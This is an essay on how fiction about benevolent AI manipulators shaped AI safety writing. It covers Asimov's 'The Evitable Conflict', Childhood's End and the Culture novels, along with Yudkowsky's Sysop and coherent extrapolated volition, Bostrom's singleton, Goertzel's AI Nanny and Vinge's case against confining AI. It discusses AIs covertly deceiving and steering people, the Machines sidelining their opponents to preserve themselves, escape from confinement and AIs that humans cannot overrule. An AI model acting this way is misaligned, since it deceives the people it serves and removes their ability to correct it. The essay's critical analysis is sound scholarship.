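# How fiction about benevolent AI manipulators influenced AI safety writing and technologists' visions

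## Three stories of benevolent control and what counts as their influence

Science fiction writers have often imagined a superior intelligence that takes charge of people for their own good. Futurists, AI safety writers and heads of AI companies have cited three such works when describing what a benevolent AI might do: Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953) and Iain M. Banks's Culture series (1987–2012). In all three, the superior beings hide something from the people they claim to help. Their influence on the people who cite them is much less clear. The stories may have helped these readers state proposals for a benevolent AI more precisely, or may have made hidden control by a kindly machine look more plausible and attractive than it is.

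A *superintelligence* is a machine intellect far more capable than any human in nearly every field. A *guardian AI* is a superintelligence that protects or guides humanity and has the power to overrule it, openly or in secret. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a government or an AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, used *Sysop* in his early writing for a benevolent superintelligence that controls access to matter and computing the way a system operator controls what users may do on a computer.

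### The Machines

"The Evitable Conflict" is the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950). In the middle of the twenty-first century, Earth is divided into four Regions, and a computer called the Machine plans the economy of each. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed small faults. World Steel is producing too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and output at the Almaden mercury mines has dropped. He tours the Regions, but his deputies play down the faults. Byerley then finds that men at each of the troubled concerns belong to the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful people who resent taking instructions from computers. He concludes that they are disobeying on purpose and decides to outlaw the Society. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells him that the Machines are causing the faults themselves, to move their opponents out of any post where they could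 do damage.

Calvin explains that executives can't sabotage the Machines by disobeying them, because the Machines compensate. Whenever an executive departs from a Machine's instructions, the departure goes into the data for the next problem, so the Machine learns how far and in which direction he strays and adjusts its next answer. An executive who always makes a tenth less steel than the Machine asks for would receive an order a ninth too high. The Machines' motive comes from the First Law of Asimov's robots, which forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Because the Machines work for everyone at once, Calvin supposes that for them the law protects humanity as a whole. Losing the Machines would wreck the economy and hurt everybody, so they protect humanity by protecting themselves, with as little injury as they can manage. A factory manager, for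 example, loses his plant but still earns a living in a job with less responsibility.

The Machines deceive everyone, from the canal engineer, who swears that his Machine gave a different answer the first time, to Byerley, the highest official on Earth. People think they are using a tool and do not know that the Machines have begun to choose humanity's direction. Calvin says this might be a farming society, a caste system or something else that people would resist if they saw it coming. When Byerley asked the Machine about the faults, it replied that the matter "admits of no explanation", which Calvin takes as a refusal to explain.

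Asimov seems to lean toward approving of this, though the story leaves room for doubt. When Byerley says "How horrible!", Calvin answers "Perhaps how wonderful!", and she has the last word in a book that treats her throughout as the person who understands robots. But when Byerley presses her, she admits that she is guessing, and Asimov never confirms the guess. A faulty Machine could also have produced the late canal and the unhelpful reply.

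### The Overlords

In *Childhood's End*, alien ships appear over Earth's principal cities while the United States and the Soviet Union are racing into space. The visitors, who become known as the Overlords, take over the supervision of international affairs and leave most other matters to humans. Their Supervisor, Karellen, deals only with Rikki Stormgren, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, and never lets him see who is speaking. Karellen promises that the Overlords will show themselves in fifty years. When they do, they look like the devils of Christian folklore, with horns and barbed tails. By then war has ended and people live in comfort, though they create very little. More than a century after the arrival, children develop psychic powers and their minds begin to merge. Karellen then explains that the Overlords serve a cosmic intelligence, the Overmind, and came to keep humanity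 alive until its children could join it. Births stop, the adults die out, many by suicide, and the last man on Earth reports what he sees as the children depart and the planet disintegrates.

The Overlords rule openly, but they hide their appearance for half a century and their purpose until they have almost achieved it. "All of our sojourn here has been based on a vast deception," Karellen tells humanity in his final speech, in a line quoted by the study guide LitCharts' *Childhood's End*. He says people were not ready for the truth. He also deceives people in smaller ways. In a passage included in Shmoop's *Childhood's End Manipulation Quotes*, Stormgren realises that Karellen has used him as bait, and is not inclined to forgive this straight away, even supposing Karellen had the best of reasons.

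Clarke's own verdict is hard to pin down, apparently by design. Most editions carry a notice that "The opinions expressed in this book are not those of the author", which leaves open, as Scraps from the Loft's *Immortal Man and Mortal Overlord* points out, whose opinions they could be. Near the close, the narrator calls humanity's fate an end that "repudiated optimism and pessimism alike", and the 2016 essay *Childhood's End* builds its discussion around that phrase. Critics have read the novel differently. Huntington's *The Unity of Childhood's End* (1974) finds in it the fullest expression of an idea of progress central to Clarke's imagination. Cox-Strong's *Utopian Wasteland* reads it as a colonial story in which a hollow utopia hides the Overlords' apocalyptic plans for the Earth. Candelaria's *The Overlord's Burden* dwells on the transformed children, whose faces Clarke describes as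 "emptier than the faces of the dead", and contrasts them with the hopeful children in his other novels of the period. Citing the Overlords simply as kindly rulers relies on the golden age in the middle of the book and leaves out the ending.

### The Minds

Banks's Culture books share a setting more than a plot. In a doctoral thesis, *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, Norman counts ten of them, from *Consider Phlebas* (1987) to *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). The Culture is a society of some thirty trillion people across the galaxy, with no money, shortages or laws. Superintelligent AIs, the Minds, run its starships and most of its Orbitals, enormous ring-shaped habitats. In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, an essay a friend posted to an internet newsgroup for him, Banks (1994) puts the status of humans aboard the ships somewhere between "passengers, pets and parasites". Anyone may call a vote on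 anything. A robot follows a murderer for life to make sure he never kills again. Most of the action happens at the edges, where a branch of the Culture deals with other civilisations and its secret service, Special Circumstances, meddles in them. In *The Player of Games* (1988), Special Circumstances sends a bored champion of board games to help bring down an empire without telling him that this is the purpose.

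The people the Culture deceives live in other societies and do not know that an outside power is working on their politics. Sometimes the Culture's own agents do not know what they are working for either. Its citizens know that the Minds rule, but they can be quite ignorant of what the Minds are doing. Banks remarks that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their passengers ask for something. Alan Jacobs's *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, describes Minds that monitor every inhabitant to ensure contentment and "appear" to stop when someone asks them to, though no citizen could check. *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, by Fetlińska, quotes David Pattie's remark that the Minds play out the main plot of *Excession* (1996) over the humans' heads.

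Banks is the least evasive of the three writers about whether the result is good. Roberts (2014) published a 2010 interview in which she asked him how far his writing endorses the Culture's point of view. "Probably too much," he answered, and then "La Culture: c'est moi." He also explained that from the start the Culture had to be able to prove, not merely assert, that it generally did the right thing, even when it interfered in other societies without permission. The proof was to be statistical, though in a novel the writer decides what the statistics are.

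Banks also presented the case against the Culture. *Consider Phlebas* begins by making the Culture look like the villain, and in *Look to Windward* (2000) one of its secret interventions leads to a catastrophic civil war. Kross (2017), in *The Revolutionary Optimism of Iain M. Banks' Culture Novels*, admires the hope in the series but thinks the books raise doubts about the morality of interference and the habit of hiring outsiders to do the dirty work. Norman reports that critics have mostly called the Culture either a utopia or an empire, and argues that it is a utopia.

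### Open rule and covert guidance

Covert guidance means steering people toward outcomes that someone judges good for them while hiding the steering or who is doing it. Under open benevolent rule, a superior power may overrule people just as often, but they know that it does and who it is. None of the three works fits entirely into either category. In Asimov's story, people know that the Machines exist and follow their advice, but do not know that the Machines now govern them through it. Clarke's humans know who governs them but not why. In the Culture, whether the guidance is covert depends on where a person lives.

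The distinction matters mostly when rulers make mistakes. People under an open ruler may be too weak to do anything about wrong or cruel decisions, which is roughly the human position under the Overlords, but they can at least see a bad decision, trace it to whoever made it and complain. Citizens of Banks's Culture can also act on such a complaint by voting or by leaving for another civilisation. When the Culture went to war with the Idirans, a religious empire, the ships and habitats that had voted against fighting declared themselves neutral and broke away.

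Secrecy removes the step on which the others depend. Francisco Villafranca, the canal engineer, complains that the Machine changed its answer, and on Calvin's theory he is right. His superior laughs this off as human nature, saying that Villafranca "wasn't going to blame himself". He would have dismissed the complaint in the same way if the Machines had misjudged Villafranca.

Neither a sysop nor a singleton needs to be secret. Computer users generally know that there is an operator, and a world government could make its decisions public. Clarke's Overlords are close to being a singleton on Earth. The Culture is not a singleton, because its Minds disagree, parts of it secede, and it shares the galaxy with a few dozen other major powers. A writer who defends a sysop by pointing to life on an Orbital is therefore recommending something different from a writer who points to Asimov's Machines,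 and the comfort of life on an Orbital does not justify control by the Machines.

### Four steps of influence

The word "influence" can cover both a joke about a story and a story that changes someone's beliefs. A four-step scale helps separate such cases. A case's place on the scale depends on what would remain if the story had never existed.

1. A borrowed name. The rocket company SpaceX calls one of its floating landing platforms *Of Course I Still Love You*, a Culture ship name that Jacobs lists among his favourites. Without Banks the platform would have some other name and work just as well.
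2. An illustration of a view already held. Jacobs objects that the contentment of the Culture's billions goes together with suffering for a few outsiders. To make this vivid he compares Special Circumstances with the child in Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", whose misery is the price of a perfect city. His objection rests on Banks's novels and would survive without Le Guin, though fewer readers would remember it.
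3. The source of a concept. Banks took the Orbital from Larry Niven's Ringworld, an artificial ring that encircles a whole star. He tells readers how to shrink a Ringworld into an Orbital and jokes that calling Niven's idea an inspiration sounds better than saying he stole it. Without Niven the Orbital might not exist, or might have another shape.
4. A premise on which an argument rests. Suppose someone argues that people could safely hand government to a superintelligence because the Minds govern trillions and treat them well. Remove the novels and nothing supports the conclusion. The Minds are kind because Banks made them so, and his essay opens with the reminder that the Culture "doesn't really exist". Yudkowsky's name for this error is generalizing from fictional evidence.

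The scale is flawed because three of its steps describe how much a text or an argument depends on a story, while "source of a concept" describes only where somebody got an idea. A person may find an idea in a novel and then defend it on grounds that don't depend on fiction. Banks argues in his essay that states and corporations would lose control over people living in space, because ships and habitats must be nearly self-sufficient and are hard to besiege without destroying them. A reader can weigh that claim without having read the Culture books. It is therefore no objection to a proposal that it came from a story, unless the story is its only support, which is a serious objection.

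### Why a citation does not settle the matter

A citation proves little more than that the writer knew the story at the time of writing. Writers often form a view first and cite a novel afterwards, because their readers will recognise it or because it marks them as members of the same circle. The same problem arises in tracing influences on fiction. Banks read *Mind Children*, a book on the future of AI by the roboticist Hans Moravec, a year or two after it appeared. It impressed him, but he told Roberts that he did not recall it changing his mind or giving him any new ideas. Had he cited the book, a historian might well have listed Moravec as a source of the Minds.

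A resemblance between two works can also wrongly suggest influence. The first part of *Childhood's End* grew out of "Guardian Angel", a short story that Clarke wrote in 1946 and magazines printed in 1950, the same year as Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict". Both stories have benevolent rulers with something to hide, but Clarke wrote his too early to have taken the idea from Asimov's. A later AI theorist may also have reached the idea independently, or through religion or politics. Influence can also go uncited. Banks said that the novelist M. John Harrison had influenced him a great deal, but in the same answer he said he could not recall consciously drawing on Harrison's *The Centauri Device* while thinking about his first Culture novel.

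Published texts are the best place to start because their dates and wording are fixed. A reader can check whether an idea appears before or after its author could have met it in fiction, and whether the argument holds without the story. Public statements by company heads are weaker evidence. A speech or social media post shows what the speaker wants an audience to associate with him, and founders who describe a happy future with machines usually have a commercial interest in promoting it.

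An interviewer can ask directly what came first and sometimes gets a plain admission, but the answer depends on memory. When Roberts asked Banks about feminist science fiction writers, Banks said that of those he admired, only Le Guin could have influenced him, and he did not know whether she had. Banks was a novelist discussing his own sources in a friendly interview and still could not say, so a chief executive's recollection of a book he read at fifteen deserves some caution.

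Surveys reach more than a handful of quotable people, and can show how many AI researchers have read these books and how they believe the books influenced them. But the answers still depend on fallible memory. Interest in AI may also have led researchers to the books rather than the reverse, since people who already find thinking machines exciting are more likely to read Banks.

Literary criticism can establish what is in a book, so it can help us judge whether someone who cites the Overlords or the Minds has read about them carefully or kept only the pleasant parts. It cannot show whom the book influenced. Philosophical argument can test whether the conclusion of a proposal for a guardian AI follows, which does not depend on whether the idea came from a novel.

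Experiments come closest to showing causation. Researchers randomly give some participants a story and others something else, so any difference in the groups' opinions afterwards must come from the story or from chance. But participants typically read for minutes and answer questions soon after, whereas the founders and theorists who cite the Culture, the cases that matter most here, may have known it for decades. An average effect on other people also doesn't show whether any particular founder or theorist would have thought differently without the books.

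## The Culture in early plans for a guardian AI

Yudkowsky started from Greg Egan's fiction, not Banks's, when he set out his Sysop Scenario in 2001. He discussed the Culture at length in 2008, mainly to argue with it.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is mostly about how to design a machine's goals. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would stay benevolent, or "Friendly," as it rewrote its own code and became far more intelligent than its makers. He wrote the document for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a nonprofit that intended to build such an AI, and he expected to lead the programming himself. He discusses the Sysop in a few pages near the end, where he considers what a Friendly AI would do with almost unlimited power.

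### The Sysop Scenario

In Egan's novel *Diaspora* most people are software. They live in "polises", computers that each hold trillions of minds or more, and the polises coexist peacefully in a loose coalition. Yudkowsky admired the book but thought Egan had skipped a problem. Everyone in it has become peaceful simply because they are free, immortal and rich, but Yudkowsky pointed out that a single aggressor is enough to start a war.

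Yudkowsky considered what would happen to such a coalition if each polis had its own superintelligence. If attack beats defence at the limits of technology, the coalition lasts until somebody builds an aggressive AI, which swallows everyone it can reach. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. For example, if one new AI in a hundred were an aggressor, the chance of getting through 500 of them without meeting one would be 0.99^500, or less than 1 percent. If defence beats attack, the result may be worse. In what he called a "hell polis", the rulers could create and torture trillions of minds behind defences that nobody outside could break.

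The card argument assumes that existing AIs can't contain a newcomer. A watchful alliance of good AIs might be able to, but its members would then be doing the Sysop's job together.

Yudkowsky proposed a single superintelligence that would act as the operating system for all the matter in the Solar System, and later for all of human space. He called it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". It would do whatever the inhabitants asked, including making them superintelligent, within rules that protected everyone else. It would refuse requests to kill someone, to upload a person into a computer against their will, or to give anyone more than their share of the Solar System's resources. It would also stop people from building a mind in order to torment it, even on a home computer. Each of the six billion people then alive would own an equal share of the Solar System. Because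 software people could copy themselves in seconds, Yudkowsky suggested that anyone creating a new citizen should have to give that citizen a minimum amount of computing power, so that people couldn't impoverish themselves by making copies.

In Yudkowsky's plan, the Sysop would come to power in stages. The first Friendly superintelligence, which he called the Transition Guide, would develop nanotechnology, build the Sysop or turn into it, and sweep the Earth with microscopic machines. It would then give everyone time to choose between living as software with a share of the Solar System and staying on Earth. The offer is generous, but it comes after the sweep and doesn't include a world without a Sysop. Even if Earth became a refuge for people who wanted to remain as they were, Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to keep a presence there, "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes", to make sure that nobody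 started a hell polis. In the Culture, by contrast, dissenting ships and habitats can leave.

Citizens would presumably learn that the Sysop existed when it made them this offer, but afterward they might rarely notice it. In a footnote, Yudkowsky imagined a version for people who disliked any appearance of interference. They could do as they pleased with the matter they controlled, and would get an "illegal operation" error only when they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone else's house. The Sysop would rule openly, since anyone could find the limits by testing them and would know what had stopped them. Asimov's Machines, by contrast, move their opponents into lesser jobs without letting them know they have been stopped.

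Yudkowsky was less committed to openness about the transition. He thought that if an AI began improving itself explosively, continuing in public might set off a worldwide panic unless society had changed a great deal by then. If it hadn't, he wanted the project to call the Institute's safety adviser, who would tell nobody else, not even Yudkowsky. Most people would therefore learn about their new government only after it had taken power.

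No human could overrule a mature Friendly AI. It would give its programmers' requests no more weight than anyone else's, and only its own values would limit its power. Yudkowsky defended this by arguing that people abuse power because evolution gave them the tendency, so a mind that had not evolved need not share it. He admitted that his verdict in favour of acquiring such power depended entirely on the claim that power corrupts only humans. But almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer opponents, so an AI whose goals were slightly wrong would have a reason to keep control even if it didn't enjoy power, and nobody could correct it.

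He hedged the scenario heavily, calling it his personal opinion. He wrote that the AI would make the choice, not its programmers, by working out what followed from its values and the facts. If someone showed that the card problem and the hell polis were not real, or that a Sysop would not help with them, he would lose his reason for expecting one. He also treated the objection that no single entity can be trusted with power as a factual claim which, if true, would lead a Friendly AI to set up several independent civilisations. He conceded that the invisible interface sounded like "a child's fantasy", and that all his speculations might be as wrong as the best guesses of a million years ago.

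### What the Sysop owes to fiction

*Diaspora* belongs mostly on the second step of the scale, as an illustration. Yudkowsky had thought about the novel for some time, since he remarks that it took him more than a year to work out which character was the tragic one. The novel gave him the word "polis" and a vivid arrangement to argue against. But his argument depends only on the possibility of many independent superintelligences, and would work as well for someone who had never read Egan.

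Elsewhere, Yudkowsky credits fiction freely. He took his gender-neutral pronouns for the AI ("ve", "ver" and "vis") from another Egan novel, *Distress*. "Wirehead", his word for an AI that pursues the signal of success instead of success itself, comes from a Larry Niven story about people who wire electrodes into their brains' pleasure centres. His reading list includes Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* and Terry Pratchett's *Feet of Clay*, which he recommends for its heartwarming golem. He cites Asimov mainly as a warning. He dismissed the Laws of Robotics as "a blatantly anthropomorphic literary device", and thought that forcing rules on an unwilling mind was the wrong approach anyway.

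Neither Banks nor Clarke appears on that list, in the references, or in the pages on the Sysop. The Sysop resembles the Minds in that both give people nearly anything they ask for and stop them from hurting one another. But Yudkowsky thanks a novelist for a pronoun, so he would probably also have thanked a novelist who gave him the idea for a system of government. He may still have read Banks by 2001 and been influenced without noticing, but Bostrom's early work on the singleton is a more likely source for part of the idea.

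### The Culture as the utopia to beat

In 2008 Yudkowsky published *Amputation of Destiny*, a blog post in a series on what he called "fun theory", the study of what would make a long and comfortable future worth living in. The post opens with a passage from *Consider Phlebas*. Yudkowsky wrote that whenever utopias in science fiction come up, somebody will mention the Culture, so "Iain Banks is the one to beat." He praised Banks for criticising the Culture while keeping it a well-meaning society of mostly happy people.

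Some of Yudkowsky's complaints about the Culture concern how its citizens live. They play very complicated games that have no lasting consequences. When they ask a Mind for something, it gives it to them instead of telling them to work it out. They don't seem to grow more intelligent, and after about four hundred years they choose to die. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that they ought to grow into Minds over time.

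He explained his main objection through C. S. Lewis's children's novel *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, in which four children help the lion Aslan free the land of Narnia from a witch. Aslan could have done it without them, so the children are "just along for the ride". The Culture has the same problem, because its humans need to be needed and the Minds don't need them.

Yudkowsky's objection to the Minds would apply just as strongly if they never lied to anyone. Partway through the post, an imaginary science fiction fan concedes that the Minds use people as pawns, but calls this "mere fictional evidence" and adds that a better society could outlaw it. Yudkowsky replies that he meant something else, and asks whether people would prefer to live without Minds if they could have the same technology, health, wealth and freedom. When the fan protests that nobody could remove the Minds and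 keep the rest, Yudkowsky answers that this makes the Minds a drawback people accept in exchange for the other benefits.

The way the Culture justifies itself does bring back hidden steering. In the passage Yudkowsky quotes, Banks writes that the one desire the Culture can't satisfy internally is the urge not to feel useless, and that its "good works" among less advanced civilisations are the sole justification for its easy life. Yudkowsky thought this morally unstable, because a society that lives by rescuing victims has no purpose left when the victims run out, and the Minds could do the rescuing better anyway. He recommended that new readers start with *The Player of Games*, whose plot supports his criticism, since the Minds give its bored hero's life meaning by deceiving him.

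As a remedy, Yudkowsky proposed either keeping superintelligences off the field where humans live or giving human-level minds different emotions, so that they would not mind being outclassed. For people already alive, he preferred the first. They would grow more intelligent at a healthy rate and then decide for themselves what sort of galaxy to create. Any superintelligence that existed in the meantime would, if possible, have no consciousness and so would not be a rival character in the story. He refused to create a conscious superintelligence on his own authority because it might amount to announcing that humanity had handed over its role to something else, which is the "amputation" in the title.

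In 2001 Yudkowsky had wanted nearly the opposite. He insisted that a Friendly AI was a mind, not a tool, and named Martin Luther King as the kind of moral thinker he was aiming at. Banks does not seem to be why he changed his mind, because by 2008 Yudkowsky already had other reasons to avoid a conscious machine. An AI that models people in detail might create simulations that are themselves people, and he thought that building an AI without consciousness would probably be easier than finding a test for which computations are safe. Creating a new kind of conscious being also can't be undone. He presented the harm to humanity's role as "yet another reason" against one.

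On the four-step scale, the Culture mostly illustrates a view that Yudkowsky could have stated without it, as his use of Narnia shows. The case for the third step is that Banks had already put the complaint into his fiction. The hero of *Consider Phlebas* fights the Culture because he believes it will end life's meaning, and the line about feeling useless is Banks's own. Yudkowsky may have found the problem there or recognised a worry he already had. The fourth step doesn't apply because he didn't treat the novels as proof of how superintelligent machines would behave.

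Several readers disagreed with him in the comments. One argued that if people may grow at their own pace, someone among six billion will choose to grow as fast as possible and overshadow everyone else. Another argued that humans need the Minds because ambitious people have wrecked every previous civilisation, which is close to Yudkowsky's own argument for the Sysop. A third noted that advanced civilisations in Banks's universe commonly Sublime, or leave for a higher form of existence, and that the Culture is unusual in choosing to stay roughly human.

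The commenter who worried about the fastest climber has the strongest case. Unless something enforces a common pace, one person's freedom to grow removes everyone else from the centre of the story, and whatever enforces the pace is a guardian. Yudkowsky can answer that an unconscious guardian would be more like a law of nature than a rival, but people may not feel that way about it. Someone hurt by knowing that a guardian could do their life's work in a second may not be much comforted to learn that it isn't conscious.

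### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky wrote in the same post that his reluctance to decide for everyone was part of the logic behind his earlier proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which he said "carefully avoids filling in any moral parameters not yet determined". In it, he tried to say what a Friendly AI should do without letting its programmers choose. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together".

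He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, since that is what he would choose if he knew. The AI would carry out the same sort of reasoning about far harder questions, starting from detailed knowledge of people's minds. Yudkowsky used three quantities to keep track of how far the result could be trusted:

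- *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are.
- *Muddle* is how far they contradict one another.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as he is now.

The AI would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agreed, but it would not simply follow the majority. A strong, clear preference among 10 percent of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one among 60 percent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Yudkowsky wrote that if our distant future selves were likely to value cheesecake for reasons we couldn't follow, the AI probably shouldn't make us eat it, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. When people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI would leave the question open and call a programmer, or suspend itself or shut down.

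These rules apply to the worry about the Minds. A programmer could not fill the galaxy with Minds because he loved Banks's novels, or forbid them because he hated the books. Where humanity had not yet decided, the AI would leave the options open. The Culture could still result if people would want it after enough thought, but nobody would have imposed it at the start.

Whether this protects human destiny depends on whether an extrapolated choice is still the person's own. The extrapolated Fred has learned things and had second thoughts that the living Fred has not. If an AI can work out where humanity would arrive after centuries of argument and take us there tomorrow, people may get the result they would have chosen without getting to choose it. Yudkowsky's bias towards vetoes reduces this danger, since an AI that mostly prevents disasters leaves people to make the rest of their own history.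 But a strong enough agreement among extrapolated selves would still allow the AI to actively steer humanity.

The proposal also doesn't rule out doing so secretly. Among the ways to help Fred, Yudkowsky lists opening the boxes to let him look, handing him box B, and quietly moving the diamond into box A. The quiet swap closely resembles how Asimov's Machines adjust an instruction to allow for an executive who won't follow it. Yudkowsky warned humans against this kind of intervention because we predict a friend's considered wishes too unreliably and are too inclined to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, he wrote, other people should accept his decision. But he added that "different precautions apply" to a superintelligence. Whether an AI following the proposal told people what it was doing would depend on whether their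 extrapolated selves wanted to be told.

In a June 2004 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky called a working Friendly AI "transparent". He meant that switching it on would be the same act as putting humanity's collective volition into effect, so the AI would not be a separate ruler. That volition could then rewrite or replace the AI, a limit on the guardian's power that was not equally explicit for the Sysop of 2001. But the limit works only if the AI extrapolates humanity's volition correctly. Ordinary people would have little means of checking that, and the plan in the message would not make the AI's decisions visible to them.

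Yudkowsky explains the definitions in his 2004 proposal using boxes, bananas and a genie, without naming any novel, and his argument does not depend on one. The link to the Culture dates from his 2008 post.

Yudkowsky began to disown the 2004 text almost immediately. Its introduction predicted that he would have an unexpected insight in late June, and a note there adds that this "took two days". According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he came to think that he had confused a procedure for starting up an AI with a description of a nice place to live. The Sysop Scenario is a description of that second kind, so his retreat from the 2004 essay also took him further from picturing the future as novelists do. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, keeps the idea, but only as a goal for people who are extremely confident that they can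 make a very advanced AI pursue complicated aims. Yudkowsky has since concluded that nobody is close to that. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call for an international halt to the race to build superintelligence.

### Bostrom's singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a category and does not commit to any particular guardian. In its definition of a singleton, the agency at the top must be able to prevent internal and external threats to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine could qualify. A singleton could also exist without a ruler, if every advanced culture came to accept the same basic values, or if a moral code that told its followers to favour one another spread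 until everyone had a reason to join.

The case for a singleton is that it could solve coordination problems. Rival powers may be unable to stop an arms race that endangers all of them, or a race to colonise space that burns up resources everyone would rather save. Competition between them could also push evolution in a direction nobody wants. These problems resemble Yudkowsky's card problem. Bostrom also gave the case against. When an ordinary state goes wrong, its rivals overtake it or intervene, its people emigrate, and its neighbours offer a better example. A bad singleton would have no rivals or neighbours, and with good enough surveillance and mind control it could last forever. He thought a good one might protect itself by keeping a variety of societies within it, but whether to do so would be its own decision. He did not recommend for or against building one, though he thought it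 more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form one.

Bostrom also raised the possibility that a superintelligent machine might govern a world while remaining "virtually undetectable in the day-to-day dealings of its inhabitants", enforcing only a few background conditions such as security. This seems to be the reverse of the Overlords, who hide their purpose but not their presence. Bostrom's machine would be closer to an invisible police force than to a covert guide, because it would prevent certain acts and otherwise leave people to pursue their own goals. He did not discuss whether the inhabitants should be told that it was there. If they weren't, and the singleton turned bad, which was his worst case, nobody would know what to blame.

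Bostrom cites no fiction in the paper, so it has no place on the four-step scale. He relies on Robin Hanson's economic model of space colonisation, work about nanotechnology and arms races, and Robert Wright's history of growing social organisation. An undetectable benevolent machine is familiar from science fiction, but anyone can also arrive at the idea by asking how little a government would need to interfere.

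Bostrom was already defending the hypothesis before the paper, in a post to a mailing list in late 1998. One possible goal he gave for a singleton was that people should be able to pursue their own aims without coercion, which is nearly what the Sysop was meant to ensure. In the same message he disagreed with "Eliezer", evidently Yudkowsky, who believed that the world could take care of itself after the Singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us. Yudkowsky had therefore probably met an argument for something like the Sysop more than two years before he published his own. Their exchange explains the similarity between their guardians better than a novel that neither of them mentions.

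Bostrom has kept the concept. The EA Forum entry on the singleton refers readers to his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for a later discussion.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* opens with an endorsement from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. Goertzel described a much more modest guardian than Yudkowsky's in a 2012 article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had suggested that if superintelligence failed to arrive, the most likely reason would be that people or machines chose not to build it. Goertzel proposed that this could happen if humanity deliberately built an "AI Nanny", somewhat more intelligent than people, to hold back dangerous technologies until we understood how to go further safely.

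The Nanny would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. Its goals would include ending disease, involuntary death and material scarcity, and stopping anyone from developing technology that threatened its work. Its limits are stricter than the Sysop's. It would be strongly reluctant to change its own goals or to increase its intelligence quickly, and it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. The deadline would work only if the Nanny's goals stayed the same for two centuries, since nobody else would be strong enough to enforce it.

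People would know the Nanny existed, because they would have decided to build it, but they would not necessarily know what it was doing. Goertzel wanted it to avoid actions that a strong majority would oppose if they knew about them in advance. An AI could meet that condition without disclosing anything, because the consent is hypothetical, as it is with Yudkowsky's extrapolated wishes.

Like the Minds, Goertzel's Nanny would watch everyone and abolish scarcity. But his argument rests on the dangers of advanced technology and doesn't depend on Banks's fiction, which rules out the fourth step. He also knew of the Sysop, which could explain the likeness without the novels. Since then he has moved towards spreading control of AI more widely. In 2017 he helped to found SingularityNET, a decentralised marketplace for AI services, which is hard to reconcile with putting one machine in charge of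 the world's surveillance.

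## Asimov's Machines and Childhood's End in writing about the Singularity

Bostrom and Yudkowsky got the word "Singularity" largely from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He referred to Asimov while arguing that nobody could control such an intelligence.

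### The Asimov dream

Vinge was answering Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology. Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming soon, but thought people could use them safely by confining them physically or building rules into them. Vinge argued against physical confinement by asking readers to imagine being held prisoner by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters, so the prisoner could easily think up "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

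Vinge's example of built-in rules was Asimov's Laws. He expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would then lead people to choose the more dangerous kind. "Still, the Asimov dream is a wonderful one," he wrote. He described a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9 percent of its time free. People would live in a universe they never really understood, "filled with benevolent gods", and Vinge added that one of his wishes might be to become one of them.

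The passage is about the Three Laws of Robotics, which make a robot protect people first, obey them second and preserve itself third. A slave that grants safe wishes follows the first two laws. Asimov's Machines decide where humanity should go without waiting for wishes. Vinge doesn't mention "The Evitable Conflict", and although nine of the thirty sources he lists are fiction, none is by Asimov or Arthur C. Clarke. Asimov's name appears in the list only in the title of a magazine. On the four-step scale, Asimov's dream illustrates a hope that Vinge thought competition would defeat, and Vinge's argument against confinement doesn't depend on it.

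Vinge came closer to the Machines later in the paper, when he asked what people should want if they could shape the Singularity as they liked. He most hoped that humans would become their own successors. He also hoped that anyone who preferred to stay unaltered would be treated kindly, perhaps even allowed to seem to be "masters of godlike slaves". If they only seemed to be masters, they would think they were giving the orders while someone else made the decisions, as people do under the Machines. Vinge put this in brackets, in a list of his most extravagant hopes, and did not discuss whether anyone should tell them the truth. He cited no story for it, and the idea of humouring the powerless is far older than Asimov.

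### The Laws without the Machines

Most people who cite Asimov on AI cite his Three Laws of Robotics. According to Robohub, a robotics site, the Laws are now much better known than "Runaround", the 1942 story that introduced them, in which a robot circles a pool of selenium because its orders to go forward and its instinct for self-preservation are equally strong. In the University of Memphis' e-mail survey *The 3 Laws of Robotics*, a robotics researcher told recipients that they surely knew the Laws, but still wrote out all three.

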